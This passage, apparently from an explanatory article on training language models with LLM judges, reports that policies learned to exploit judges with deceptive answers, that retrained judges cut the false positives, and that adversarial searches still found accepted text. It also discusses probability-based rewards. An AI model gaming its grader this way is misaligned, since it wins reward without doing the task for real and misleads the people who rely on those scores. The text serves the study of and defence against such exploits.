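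Developers can also train a judge on deceptive answers it wrongly accepted. Li, Wu and Liu did this with the judge used in their collapsed runs. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight of the earlier collapses across two datasets. A new search still found text that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so a stronger policy might exploit them again.

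### Rewards without an equivalence test

Some methods avoid comparing answers. Once the policy has written its reasoning, they use the probability it assigns to the reference answer as the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, one version separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based grader and 0.69 for a model-based one. The reward still depends on how the reference is worded. If the policy's reasoning about the draining tank leads to "two and a half hours", it may assign a low probability to "150 minutes", so correct reasoning receives a low reward. Developers also need a grader to test the finished model, and papers that used different graders have reported different scores for the same method.
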